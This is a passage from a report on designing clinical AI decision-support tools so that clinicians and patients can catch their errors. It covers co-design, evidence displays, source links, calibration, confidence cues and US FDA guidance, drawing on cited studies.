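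Poor lighting in some clinics spoiled the photographs, and the system refused to grade those below its quality standard. Refusing a blurred image avoids a wrong reading, but a patient could then have to travel to a specialist even though the nurse saw nothing wrong in the picture. Slow internet connections kept other patients waiting. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses also differed in how well they could read the photographs themselves, so some were better able than others to question a result.

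*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, reported that such a system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Nobody could have learned about the problems with lighting or travel from that figure. Retina specialists also reread every image as a safeguard, so patients' safety did not depend on nurses catching errors. A clinic that adopted the system without the specialists would rely much more on its nurses to catch them.

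Beede, quoted in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, concluded that developers should evaluate a tool in real clinics and engage with clinicians and patients before deploying it widely.

### Mapping who decides what

After observing the work, the team can map the decision. For each output, the map shows who receives it, what else that person can see, what they are allowed to do about it and whom they have to persuade. The person who sees an output is often not the one who can act on it.

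The designers of Sepsis Watch, a sepsis-prediction tool at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, built it around the separate roles of nurses and physicians (Sendak et al., 2020). A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team monitored the patients whom the model rated as high-risk and phoned the emergency physician, who decided on treatment. This spared physicians a stream of automatic alerts, but it gave nurses the delicate job of phoning busy physicians about patients already in the physicians' care. If the nurse cannot explain why the model rated a patient as high-risk, the physician can examine the patient but has little else to check.

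The map also helps the team decide whom to invite, because people in different positions notice different problems.

| Participant | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Senior clinicians | Reasoning that makes no medical sense, and exceptions the developers have not heard of |
| Junior clinicians | Errors that look convincing to someone with little experience, and advice they would feel unable to overrule |
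| Nurses and technicians | How data really enter the system, and what staff do when it fails |
| People who receive the decision, such as pharmacists or specialists | What they need to know to act on it or question it |
| Patients | Mistakes in the record, their own priorities, and the burden of extra tests and travel |

### Building prototypes that can fail

Early prototypes should take so little work to make that designers can easily discard them. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) began with mock-ups of a tool to help primary care clinicians choose antidepressants. Doctors mostly find the right antidepressant by trial and error, and about a third of patients have still not recovered after trying four drugs. Ten clinicians discussed the mock-ups in half-hour video sessions.

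One mock-up showed the risk that a patient would soon abandon treatment. The clinicians could say what they would do about a high risk, such as arranging an earlier follow-up or adding therapy. Another showed the probability that a patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months. Some clinicians couldn't think of anything to do with this score. One said it might encourage longer gaps between later appointments, and another worried that supposedly stable patients would suffer side effects at home without getting in touch. This harm could occur even if the score was accurate, and it belongs in the hazard log.

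The mock-ups also explained each prediction with a chart of the items in the patient's record that had contributed to it. Clinicians found the charts unnecessary, and one called the items "a little random". Primary care appointments in the United States average only 20 minutes, and the clinicians did not expect to judge whether to trust the tool in each one. They wanted to decide once, based on trials and their colleagues' experience. Jacobs and colleagues replaced the charts with a link explaining how researchers had validated the model.

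Eight clinicians, four of them from the first round, then tried a more realistic prototype. Some of its outputs surprised them, such as a high risk of abandoning treatment for an apparently ordinary patient, or a favourable rating for a drug they seldom prescribed. Most rejected advice that contradicted their knowledge or the guidelines, but they also wanted to know the reason for it. Jacobs and colleagues therefore proposed on-demand explanations of how and why the advice departed from standard care, but did not build or test them.

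The proposal suits a short appointment, but it only works if the output surprises the clinician. If the tool recommends the usual drug and that drug is wrong for the patient, the clinician has no reason to open the explanation. Jacobs and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They write that if clinicians have no time to review each output, designers have to establish beforehand when the tool is likely to err and when it should not appear.

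### Trying cases in which the tool is wrong

The team should test a prototype that mixes correct outputs with wrong ones from the hazard log, including omissions, because it learns little about checking from a prototype that is always right. Participants work through the cases aloud while someone notes what they look at before they agree or disagree with each output. Afterwards, the team tells them which outputs were wrong and asks what would have helped. The aim at this stage is to find out why people miss errors. A formal usability test can measure how many they catch.

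In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) included wrong predictions when they evaluated AICare. The tool estimates the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. It charts how the risk has changed over time, lists the test results that contributed most and adds a written summary. Sixteen clinicians each assessed ten real, anonymised cases, five with AICare and five with the same records in a plain display.

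During the sessions, a chief physician noticed that the written summary flagged a digestive disease although the recorded value for it was zero. An obstetrician wanted the tool to give the risks for particular weeks of pregnancy instead of general advice. Several participants found the risk chart messy or overwhelming when it displayed many test results at once.

In screen recordings of 12 clinicians using AICare, seniors examined the evidence more actively than juniors. The nine seniors hovered over points on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, against 0.6 for the three juniors. Zhu and colleagues had developed the tool over six years with senior kidney specialists and obstetricians, who may have shaped it to suit their own way of checking. The sample is too small to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason to involve juniors in the design from the start.

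Watching people use a prototype can also reveal influences they would not report. In their second study, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 intensive-care fellows, doctors in advanced specialist training, to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis cases. For three of the four, each fellow saw a screen with one or more "reasoning cues". These are separate pieces of AI information, such as an unusual feature of the case or the treatments that similar patients received.

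For one patient, 12 of the 19 fellows whose screens mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, considered giving them, compared with one of the six fellows without AI. Mentioning a treatment could lead doctors to consider it whether or not the screen favored it, which matters if the treatment is a bad idea.

Another cue flagged a patient's history of heart-valve disease, a possible reason to limit fluids, but her notes said that a recent scan had found no current valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the cue checked it by looking for further evidence and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. Fellows said they wanted such cues only after forming their own impression of the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any of the cues improved decisions.

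### What patients add

Patients can catch errors that nobody could find by reading the record. The man in London whose notes wrongly listed type 2 diabetes could have told a doctor that he had never had it. Patients also know whether they take their tablets, how much they drink and which side effects they would not accept.

In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people with at least two long-term conditions. Each participant received a printed or emailed mock-up of a tool that compared antidepressants for a fictional patient, Janet, and showed the predicted effects of each drug on her other illnesses. A panel of nine people with experience of multiple conditions, as patients or carers, had helped the researchers develop Janet's story and the interview questions.

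Many of the interviewees thought the tool would be useful, and one said it could remind a doctor about a forgotten kidney problem. They also described obstacles to checking its output. Some could not follow abbreviations such as HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, and one struggled to read white text on blue. Many doubted that a ten-minute appointment left time to go through the output, so some suggested longer appointments or sending it to patients beforehand. Interviewees asked where the data came from and whether drug companies had influenced the advice. One wondered whether doctors would feel pressure to follow the algorithm rather than override it.

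Some also pointed out that the tool might give poor advice to patients who had not been honest about their drinking. A doctor cannot detect this error by comparing the advice with the record, because the record contains the same false information. The redesigned depression tool partly addresses this problem by letting the clinician add or remove symptoms such as fatigue and see how the recommendations change, so a patient in the room can correct the inputs. The clinicians had asked for ways to involve patients, although Jacobs and colleagues had not yet consulted any patients.

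### Keeping users in the group that approves changes

Small changes after release can add up to make a tool harder to check. Suppose a developer tidies a crowded screen by moving the latest blood results behind an extra click. The developer may consider this cosmetic, but a nurse on the approval group can point out that nobody will make the extra click during a busy shift. The group should review changes to layout, wording and alert thresholds as well as new versions of the model, and the users in the group need the power to delay a change until someone has tried it on realistic cases.

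If several departments use the tool, the design group should include users from more than one. In AICare, the kidney specialists' timeline runs by calendar date and the obstetricians' by week of pregnancy, so a change that helps one department could confuse the other. Hospitals should also give members paid time for the work. They should rotate the members, because people who have served for years know the tool too well to notice what confuses a newcomer.

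### How involvement goes wrong

Enthusiasts are the easiest people to recruit. Zhu and colleagues found participants through professional contacts, and Jacobs and colleagues relied on volunteers from an email list at one academic medical centre. Spurway and colleagues interviewed only people who had completed an earlier interview about AI, and ten others who had agreed to be contacted again declined or were unavailable. They acknowledge that their participants may have been unusually interested, healthy or comfortable with technology, and that people from ethnic minorities were underrepresented.

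A team has probably drawn its participants from too narrow a group if the same few people attend every session and nobody says they would ignore the tool. It can recruit on night shifts and in understaffed clinics, and invite people who routinely override existing alerts. It should also record who declined and why, because a nurse who is too busy for a half-hour interview may also be too busy to check the tool's outputs.

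Another common failure is to consult users only after making the main choices. In *Co-design of human-centered, explainable AI for clinical decision support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) asked healthcare providers to help improve the screen that presented an AI's explanations, but not to help develop the method that generated them, because the team considered that work extremely technical.

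Clinicians can influence the choice of model without understanding the mathematics. In early interviews for AICare, they rejected models that produced a single risk score, because it did not show how the disease had progressed. Zhu and colleagues switched to a type of model that could show changes over time. Consultation has probably come too late if all the feedback concerns colours and labels, or if the team cannot name an output that it dropped because of what users said.

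Teams also mistake what users like for what helps them. Panigutti and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in the AI, but they tested this with correct suggestions. More trust is useful in that situation but dangerous when the suggestion is wrong. People sometimes dislike the interfaces that help them most. Satisfaction scores and remarks such as "I would use this" therefore don't show whether users can check the tool.

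### Does involvement help people catch errors?

The results for AICare show how far apart confidence and accuracy can be.

| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, out of 100 (16 clinicians) | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (16 clinicians) | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Correct assessments (8 kidney clinicians) | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct assessments, seniors only (5) | 56.0% | 80.0% |
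| Correct assessments, juniors only (3) | 73.3% | 60.0% |

The changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but the changes in accuracy were not. The three juniors, assessing five cases each way, gave 11 correct answers out of 15 without the tool and 9 with it. This apparent decline could easily be chance, and so could the seniors' improvement. But the clinicians' greater confidence is not evidence that they had become better at spotting mistakes.

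The accuracy figures also combine cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. The model was wrong about two of the ten kidney cases, so the eight clinicians together probably saw a wrong prediction only about eight times while using AICare. That is far too few to estimate how often users miss the model's errors.

The other studies provide even less evidence about error detection. Jacobs and colleagues collected opinions of prototypes, as did Spurway and colleagues. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) consulted health professionals and people who tracked their own health before building a dashboard with AI summaries, but they state that they did not aim to evaluate its clinical effectiveness. None of these teams compared a tool that users had helped design with one that developers had designed alone.

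There is better evidence that participants can find hazards during design. Clinicians warned that a reassuring score could reduce follow-up, a physician spotted a disease that contradicted the data, and patients pointed out that honest-looking records can be false. Developers can remove such problems before release so that fewer errors reach users, but this may not help users catch more of the errors that remain.

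To test whether co-design helps users catch a model's errors, researchers could build two interfaces for the same model, one with users and one without, and plant the same errors in both. They would then need to test both on clinicians who had helped design neither. Until someone does this, a supplier's statement that clinicians co-designed its tool gives a hospital some reason to expect it to fit the work, but no estimate of how many errors its staff will miss.

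## Showing the evidence behind an output

How easily users can check an output depends largely on what the screen shows. A nurse who sees only a sepsis score has to work out which results to look up. If the screen also lists the results behind the score, with their dates, the nurse can see in seconds that one is missing. But designers can add a lot of information to a screen without making errors easier to find.

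### What a screen can offer

The simplest evidence to show is the input data, meaning the measurements and notes the tool used. A source link connects a statement in the output to the record, recording or guideline passage that supports it. Some tools also show similar past cases and what happened to those patients.

Feature weights show how much each input raised or lowered a score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes one way to estimate these weights, which is to delete or mask one input at a time and measure how much the output changes. A heat map colours the areas of an image that most influenced the result. A written rationale gives reasons for the output in prose, and now often comes from a language model. The screen can also show facts about the tool, such as which patients' data its developers trained it on, how well it did in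 tests and where it is known to fail.

| Shown on the screen | Errors it could expose | Errors it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Input data used | Old, missing or mistyped values | A wrong conclusion from correct data, unless the user can redo the reasoning |
| Source links | Statements that the record or guideline does not support | Relevant passages that nobody linked, and mistakes in the source |
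| Similar past cases | A comparison group unlike the patient | Differences the record does not capture, and cases the software passed over |
| Feature weights or heat maps | Reliance on something plainly irrelevant | A misreading of something relevant |
| Written rationale | Contradictions, and claims the user knows to be false | Omissions, and false claims that sound right |
| Facts about the tool | Use on patients for whom nobody has tested it | Whether this particular output is wrong |

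Only the input data and the source links lead the user directly to evidence about the patient or the treatment. Past cases are also real, but the software selected them. Feature weights describe the tool's behaviour, so they can reveal a strange reason for an output but cannot confirm that a sensible-looking reason is correct. Sun adds that weights for single items miss combinations. A drug and a kidney result may each look unremarkable in a list of weights but be dangerous together.

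Facts about the tool are most useful when they are specific. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people notice false AI answers. In one, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A warning like "Often misses sepsis in patients without a recent blood count" should therefore help a nurse more than "may contain errors", because the nurse then knows when to check. A confidence figure suggests how much to doubt an output, but not where the mistake might be.

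### Heat maps and biased predictions

By 2023, regulatory guidance called for AI models to include explanations to limit the harm from the models' errors, but nobody had established that explanations do this. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether they do with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023).

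Each case gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient in acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

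Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the loss.

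According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting had good grounds for ignoring the prediction, but perhaps many didn't understand it. A coloured patch over a bone shows which part of the image the model used, and the clinician has to guess which feature there affected the prediction.

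Later work on heat maps is no more encouraging. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. These averages don't show how accurate the neurosurgeons were on the scans the AI got wrong.

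Clinicians may still like heat maps. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians gave one type high ratings for clarity and trust. Some studies include only correct AI advice, such as the experiment by Panigutti and colleagues and the one in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*.

### Why a fluent rationale persuades

Language models can explain an output in a paragraph that anyone can read, instead of with a coloured patch, but they can also write a good paragraph for a wrong answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It justified every answer, and nine of the 12 justifications for wrong answers contained no internal contradiction.

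If a tool can produce equally convincing reasons for either answer, the user learns almost nothing about which answer is right from the fact that it gave reasons. The individual claims in a rationale can still be worth checking, but the rationale may give the user no way to check them. For example, if a rationale includes the claim "The patient's kidney function has declined" without a value or a date, the doctor has to search the record to test it.

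The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its answer. Sun distinguishes plausibility, or whether an explanation seems coherent to people, from faithfulness, or whether it reflects what the model did. A persuasive explanation can be unfaithful, and users cannot tell by reading it. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in a preliminary study, and many assumed that its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers.

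### Explanations against sources

Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, meaning they fixed their analysis plan in advance. Blanchard and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas explanations may only make it feel complete.

The 308 participants, all US adults recruited online, each answered eight of the questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The sources were real and mostly accurate. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

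| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants followed answers shown without explanations or sources more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what designers want.

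Participants accepted fewer wrong answers with sources alone than with sources and an explanation, but they also rejected more right ones. If the rates in the table held for an AI of any accuracy, adding the explanation would produce more correct decisions overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most clinical tools are designed to be more accurate than that. A hospital might still prefer sources alone for outputs where accepting an error does far more harm than rejecting good advice, such as a recommendation to stop an essential drug.

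Links also had less effect than the averages suggest, because most participants ignored them. Of the 308, 189 never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a relevant source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who click may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

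Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South America's people in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the gap. The finding still suggests that a rationale should give specific values, because without them this kind of contradiction cannot appear.

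The participants were members of the public answering trivia questions, and a cardiologist reading about heart failure has much more knowledge to use in checking an explanation. But the physicians in the Pakistani trial also had relevant knowledge, and mistakes in ChatGPT's recommendations still lowered their scores.

### Putting the evidence on the screen

If people do not follow links, designers can show the evidence on the same screen as the output. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims of the kind professional fact-checkers investigate. The screen included two boxes, each containing an evidence document that participants could open with one click. They had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

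One group saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

Those numbers look far better than Kim's, but the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Warren and colleagues designed the task to make people evaluate the AI, and "do more research" was a safe choice that Kim's participants did not have. All three groups also had the evidence, so the experiment does not show how they would have done without it. Still, the amount of reading is striking, and the location of the documents is a likely reason.

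Explanations did not measurably change how often people used wrong verdicts, but they did reduce reading. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. Reading less could be efficient when the explanation summarizes the documents fairly, but it is risky when the explanation leaves something out, because a reader would notice the omission by reading the documents. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above explanations, which would take a designer very little work.

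Participants also wanted to know who had written the evidence, but the researchers had deliberately hidden this. Some guessed from the writing style or treated statistics as a sign of quality. A source link in a hospital should therefore give the author, the type of document and the date. "Type 2 diabetes" in a specialist's letter from last month deserves more weight than the same words in an old list that staff have copied from note to note.

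### How an answer with sources can still be wrong

An accurate-looking link can fail in several places. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, built a tool that helps food scientists check answers from a language model that searches a database of research findings. They distinguish three questions, which carry over easily to a patient's record:

- Does the linked passage support the statement? A letter may say that the hospital ruled out diabetes, while the summary lists diabetes.
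- Did the software find the right passage? It may link to last year's kidney result although a newer one exists.
- Is the source itself correct? The record may contain a diagnosis that belongs to another patient.

The reader can answer the question about support by opening the link and reading the passage carefully. To check whether the software chose the right passage, the reader needs to see the alternatives, such as a list of all the recent kidney results with the chosen one marked. The third question requires evidence from outside the record, and the patient is often the best source.

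Omissions are even harder to check. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a user asked why spinach is good for gout, and the software did not recognise spinach as something to look up. The only sign was that a table of search terms had no row for spinach. When six researchers with food-science experience used the finished tool, some noticed gaps because they knew the subject. But users could not check for information that was missing from both the search results and their own knowledge.

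Links to the evidence let a doctor who has never met the patient check what the tool included, but they give little protection against what it left out.

### Reasons in the language of clinicians

Another proposal is to change the model's output so that it gives reasons clinicians already know how to debate. *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) starts from the meetings at which specialists plan treatment for complicated diseases such as cancer. A surgeon may not be able to read a pathology slide, or a pathologist a scan, so they discuss the patient using concepts they share, such as the tumour's site and stage, other illnesses and frailty.

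Banerji and colleagues want clinical AI to justify its predictions in the terms doctors use. They point out that a heat map can show that a skin-cancer model is relying on pen marks beside a mole. But if the map highlights the mole itself, even an experienced doctor may not know whether the coloured pixels mean anything. A dermatologist would instead talk about asymmetry, an irregular border or colour.

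One way to show the evidence behind an output is to use a concept bottleneck model. Developers train it to predict chosen concepts as well as the outcome, and the predicted concepts serve as evidence for the recommendation. For a cancer patient, the model might estimate the tumour's stage and grade and use these to recommend a treatment. If the clinical team sees that the stage is wrong, it knows not to rely on the recommendation. It can also correct the stage and get a revised recommendation.

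Users can change a stated reason and see whether the output changes, which is an advantage over a written rationale. If a doctor changes the disease stage and the recommendation changes, the stage affected the model's output. If nothing changes, the stated reason may have had little influence. Some versions also estimate how much of a prediction depends on "unknown concepts", patterns in the data that none of the named concepts explain. The team can investigate or discard predictions that depend heavily on them.

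A plausible concept can still mislead, just as a plausible paragraph can, because the stage on the screen is itself an AI output. Banerji and colleagues write that the team would "immediately" know not to rely on a prediction with the wrong stage, but it would know this only if someone had worked out the right stage from the scan or the pathology report. If everyone takes the stage from the tool and it is wrong, the discussion will start from that error. A wrong stage may also be more persuasive than a heat map because it sounds like something a colleague would say.

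A correct concept can also accompany bad advice. For example, a model may identify the stage correctly but give too little weight to the patient's frailty. Banerji and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians trust recommendations more when tools present these concepts, which is a drawback when the advice is bad.

Concepts are probably worth showing where the user can check each one separately. A dermatologist can test a specific claim such as "irregular border" against a clear photograph of the mole, but without the photograph the words are just a short rationale. Each concept therefore needs its own link to the image, measurement or report it summarises.

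### One recommendation shown two ways

Suppose a tool advises a hospital doctor to stop a patient's anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Some anticoagulants build up when the kidneys work poorly and can cause serious bleeding, but stopping one needlessly can lead to a stroke. In this example, the guideline threshold for stopping the drug is a kidney clearance (a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) below 30 millilitres per minute. The patient, threshold and results are all invented.

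In the paragraph version, the user reads that the patient's kidney function has declined, that the drug builds up when the kidneys clear it slowly, that older patients bleed more easily, and that guidelines recommend stopping treatment in such cases. Most of this would be true of any elderly patient with failing kidneys.

The linked version shows the same recommendation with two lines under it. One reads "Kidney clearance 26, 14 March" and links to the laboratory report. The other quotes the guideline's sentence about this drug and links to the page it comes from.

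A design team could plant the same errors in both versions.

| Planted error | Paragraph of reasons | Links to result, date and guideline |
|---|---|---|
| The result is eight months old, and a newer one is normal | Hidden | Exposed by the date |
| The report gives a clearance of 62, not 26 | Hidden | Exposed on opening the report |
| The guideline says to halve the dose, not to stop | Hidden unless the doctor knows the guideline | Exposed by the quoted sentence |
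| The guideline sentence is about another anticoagulant | Hidden | Exposed if the sentence names the drug |
| The patient had a clot in the lung two weeks ago | Hidden unless the doctor knows the history | Hidden unless the doctor knows the history |
| The laboratory mixed up two patients' samples | Hidden | Hidden unless earlier results appear alongside |

"Exposed" means only that a doctor who looks could see the mistake. Two of the errors are visible without a click, which matters because many of Kim's participants never opened a source. The team could also make the wrong clearance easier to spot by showing the relevant line of the laboratory report on the screen.

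Neither version helps users notice that the tool missed the recent clot, which may be the most dangerous error in the table. More links to the data the tool used won't help if the clot wasn't in that data. The designers could instead require every recommendation to stop an anticoagulant to appear with the reason it was prescribed and any recent clots, whether or not the model used that information. A short chart of past kidney results would help users catch the mixed-up samples, since a sudden unexplained drop is a reason to repeat the test.

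The linked version also makes it easier to answer for the decision. A doctor who has checked the links can say that clearance was 26 that morning and that the guideline recommends stopping this drug below 30, while one who has read only the paragraph can say little more than that the tool reported poor kidney function.

### What US rules require

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software depends partly on whether a professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA currently interprets that exclusion. The agency issued this guidance on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

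*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), Innolitics' transcript of the FDA document, lists four criteria that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as laboratory results and guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

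Software that fails a criterion remains a device that the FDA can regulate, but it is not banned. The image tools in the heat map experiments would therefore be devices however well their outputs were explained. The anticoagulant tool might qualify for the exclusion because it uses a single laboratory result and a guideline, and the linked version would have a stronger case for meeting the review criterion. The tool gives only one recommendation, which counts against it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

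In its 2022 guidance, the FDA asked developers for a detailed description of the inputs and the algorithm's logic, but under the new version it accepts a more general account of their approach, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Users probably lose little by this when checking a single output, because a description of the algorithm would not have helped the doctor notice an old kidney result. The more useful part of the guidance, described in a National Law Review article, is the request for relevant information about the patient and for what is known and unknown in the case.

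Another National Law Review article reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can review the basis for its output.

The criterion concerns what the software is intended to allow, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians catch errors. All of Kim's participants could have reviewed the basis of Theta's answers, but most never opened a source. The FDA does not review excluded software as a device before it reaches the ward, so a product with a stronger case on paper for independent review may leave more of the testing to the hospital.

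Separately, the federal health department's office for health IT completed a rule in December 2023, known as HTI-1, that required certified electronic health record systems to give users "source attributes" for the decision-support tools that come with the system. For predictive models, these attributes include the model's purpose, its training data, uses to avoid, and how the developer tested it. They can help a hospital decide whether a model suits its patients, but users can't tell from them that a particular output is based on an old result.

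In December 2025, the same office proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. Hospitals should check which version of the rule is in force before they rely on receiving the information. It is safer to write the list into the contract with the supplier and require the supplier to update it whenever the model changes.

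## Showing uncertainty and withholding unreliable answers

Even with good links to the evidence, a doctor who receives hundreds of outputs a week cannot check them all with equal care, so it would help to know which are most likely to be wrong. A tool can show how confident it is in each output, or it can withhold an answer and pass the case to a person (abstention). Both approaches work only if the tool's confidence predicts its errors well.

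### What calibration tells a user

Calibration is the match between a tool's stated confidence and its accuracy. A hospital can measure it by taking past outputs whose correct answers it knows, grouping them by stated confidence, and counting how many in each group were right.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 237 | 79% |
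| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |

The tool is well calibrated at 60% and 80% confidence but overconfident at 95%, where users have the least reason to check. Of the 600 outputs it gave 95% confidence, 90 are wrong, compared with about 30 if that confidence were accurate. Those 90 are almost half of all the tool's errors.

A tool can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for some patients. Suppose it shows 90% confidence for 1,000 patients and is correct for 900 of them. If it is correct for 752 of the 800 patients under 70 (94%), it is correct for only 148 of the 200 older patients (74%). A geriatrician who relies on the 90% figure would overestimate the tool's accuracy for these older patients by 16 percentage points.

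Moving a tool to a new hospital can make it poorly calibrated even if the software works as before. For example, a pattern on a scan might be nine times as common in people with a disease as in people without it. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, someone with the pattern has a 90% chance of having it. In a general clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the chance is only 50%, but a tool calibrated in the specialist clinic would still show 90%.

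A tool can also be perfectly calibrated without helping users find errors. If it is right 92% of the time and shows "92%" on every output, the figure is accurate but doesn't show users which outputs to check. Hospitals therefore need to know whether the tool's confidence is lower on the outputs that turn out to be wrong. They may have to measure this themselves, because studies of clinical language models rarely report uncertainty, according to the systematic reviews cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on calibrating medical AI.

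### Ways of showing confidence

Designers can present the same uncertainty in several ways, and each is open to a different misreading.

| Display | Example | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Pneumonia, 87%" | Treating a rough estimate as precise |
| Range | "Pneumonia, 65–95%" | Picking whichever end fits one's first impression |
| Words | "Pneumonia is likely" | Reading "likely" as 60% when the developer meant 90% |
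| Colour | Green light | Taking green to mean that no check is necessary |
| Set of diagnoses | "Pneumonia, heart failure or lung clot" | Assuming that the right answer must be in the set |

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Presenting a differential diagnosis (a list of possible conditions) made them more likely to follow incorrect advice, even though such a list reminds doctors of alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. This second result seems to conflict with the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more wrong answers. One possible reason for the difference is that the radiologists could check each step against a CT or MRI image.

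Colours and risk bands can prompt unnecessary action as well as complacency. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a mammography study in which AI sorted examinations into risk categories. The intermediate category contained 7,365 false positives, compared with 3,625 in the elevated category. The researchers warned that recall rates would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to recall every woman in the intermediate category.

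When a tool expresses uncertainty in words, the tone of the whole output may matter as much as the label. Sánchez suggests that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than an output deserves, but found no study that had tested this directly.

A display can also make users more confident without making them re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. The study calls this "passive reassurance".

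Uncertainty expressed as a number is easy to audit because the hospital can compare the number with actual results. The number needs a clear label, since "87%" could mean either the chance that the patient has pneumonia or how often the tool is right about similar patients.

### A trial of confidence cues

In a June 2026 preprint, Qazi and colleagues tested whether a confidence display helps physicians resist wrong advice. In their earlier trial, errors planted in ChatGPT's advice had lowered the scores of physicians with AI training. The new trial randomly assigned 72 physicians, also with AI training, to see ChatGPT's advice with or without extra cues.

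Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

Three language models produced the rating and the light. According to the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

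- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
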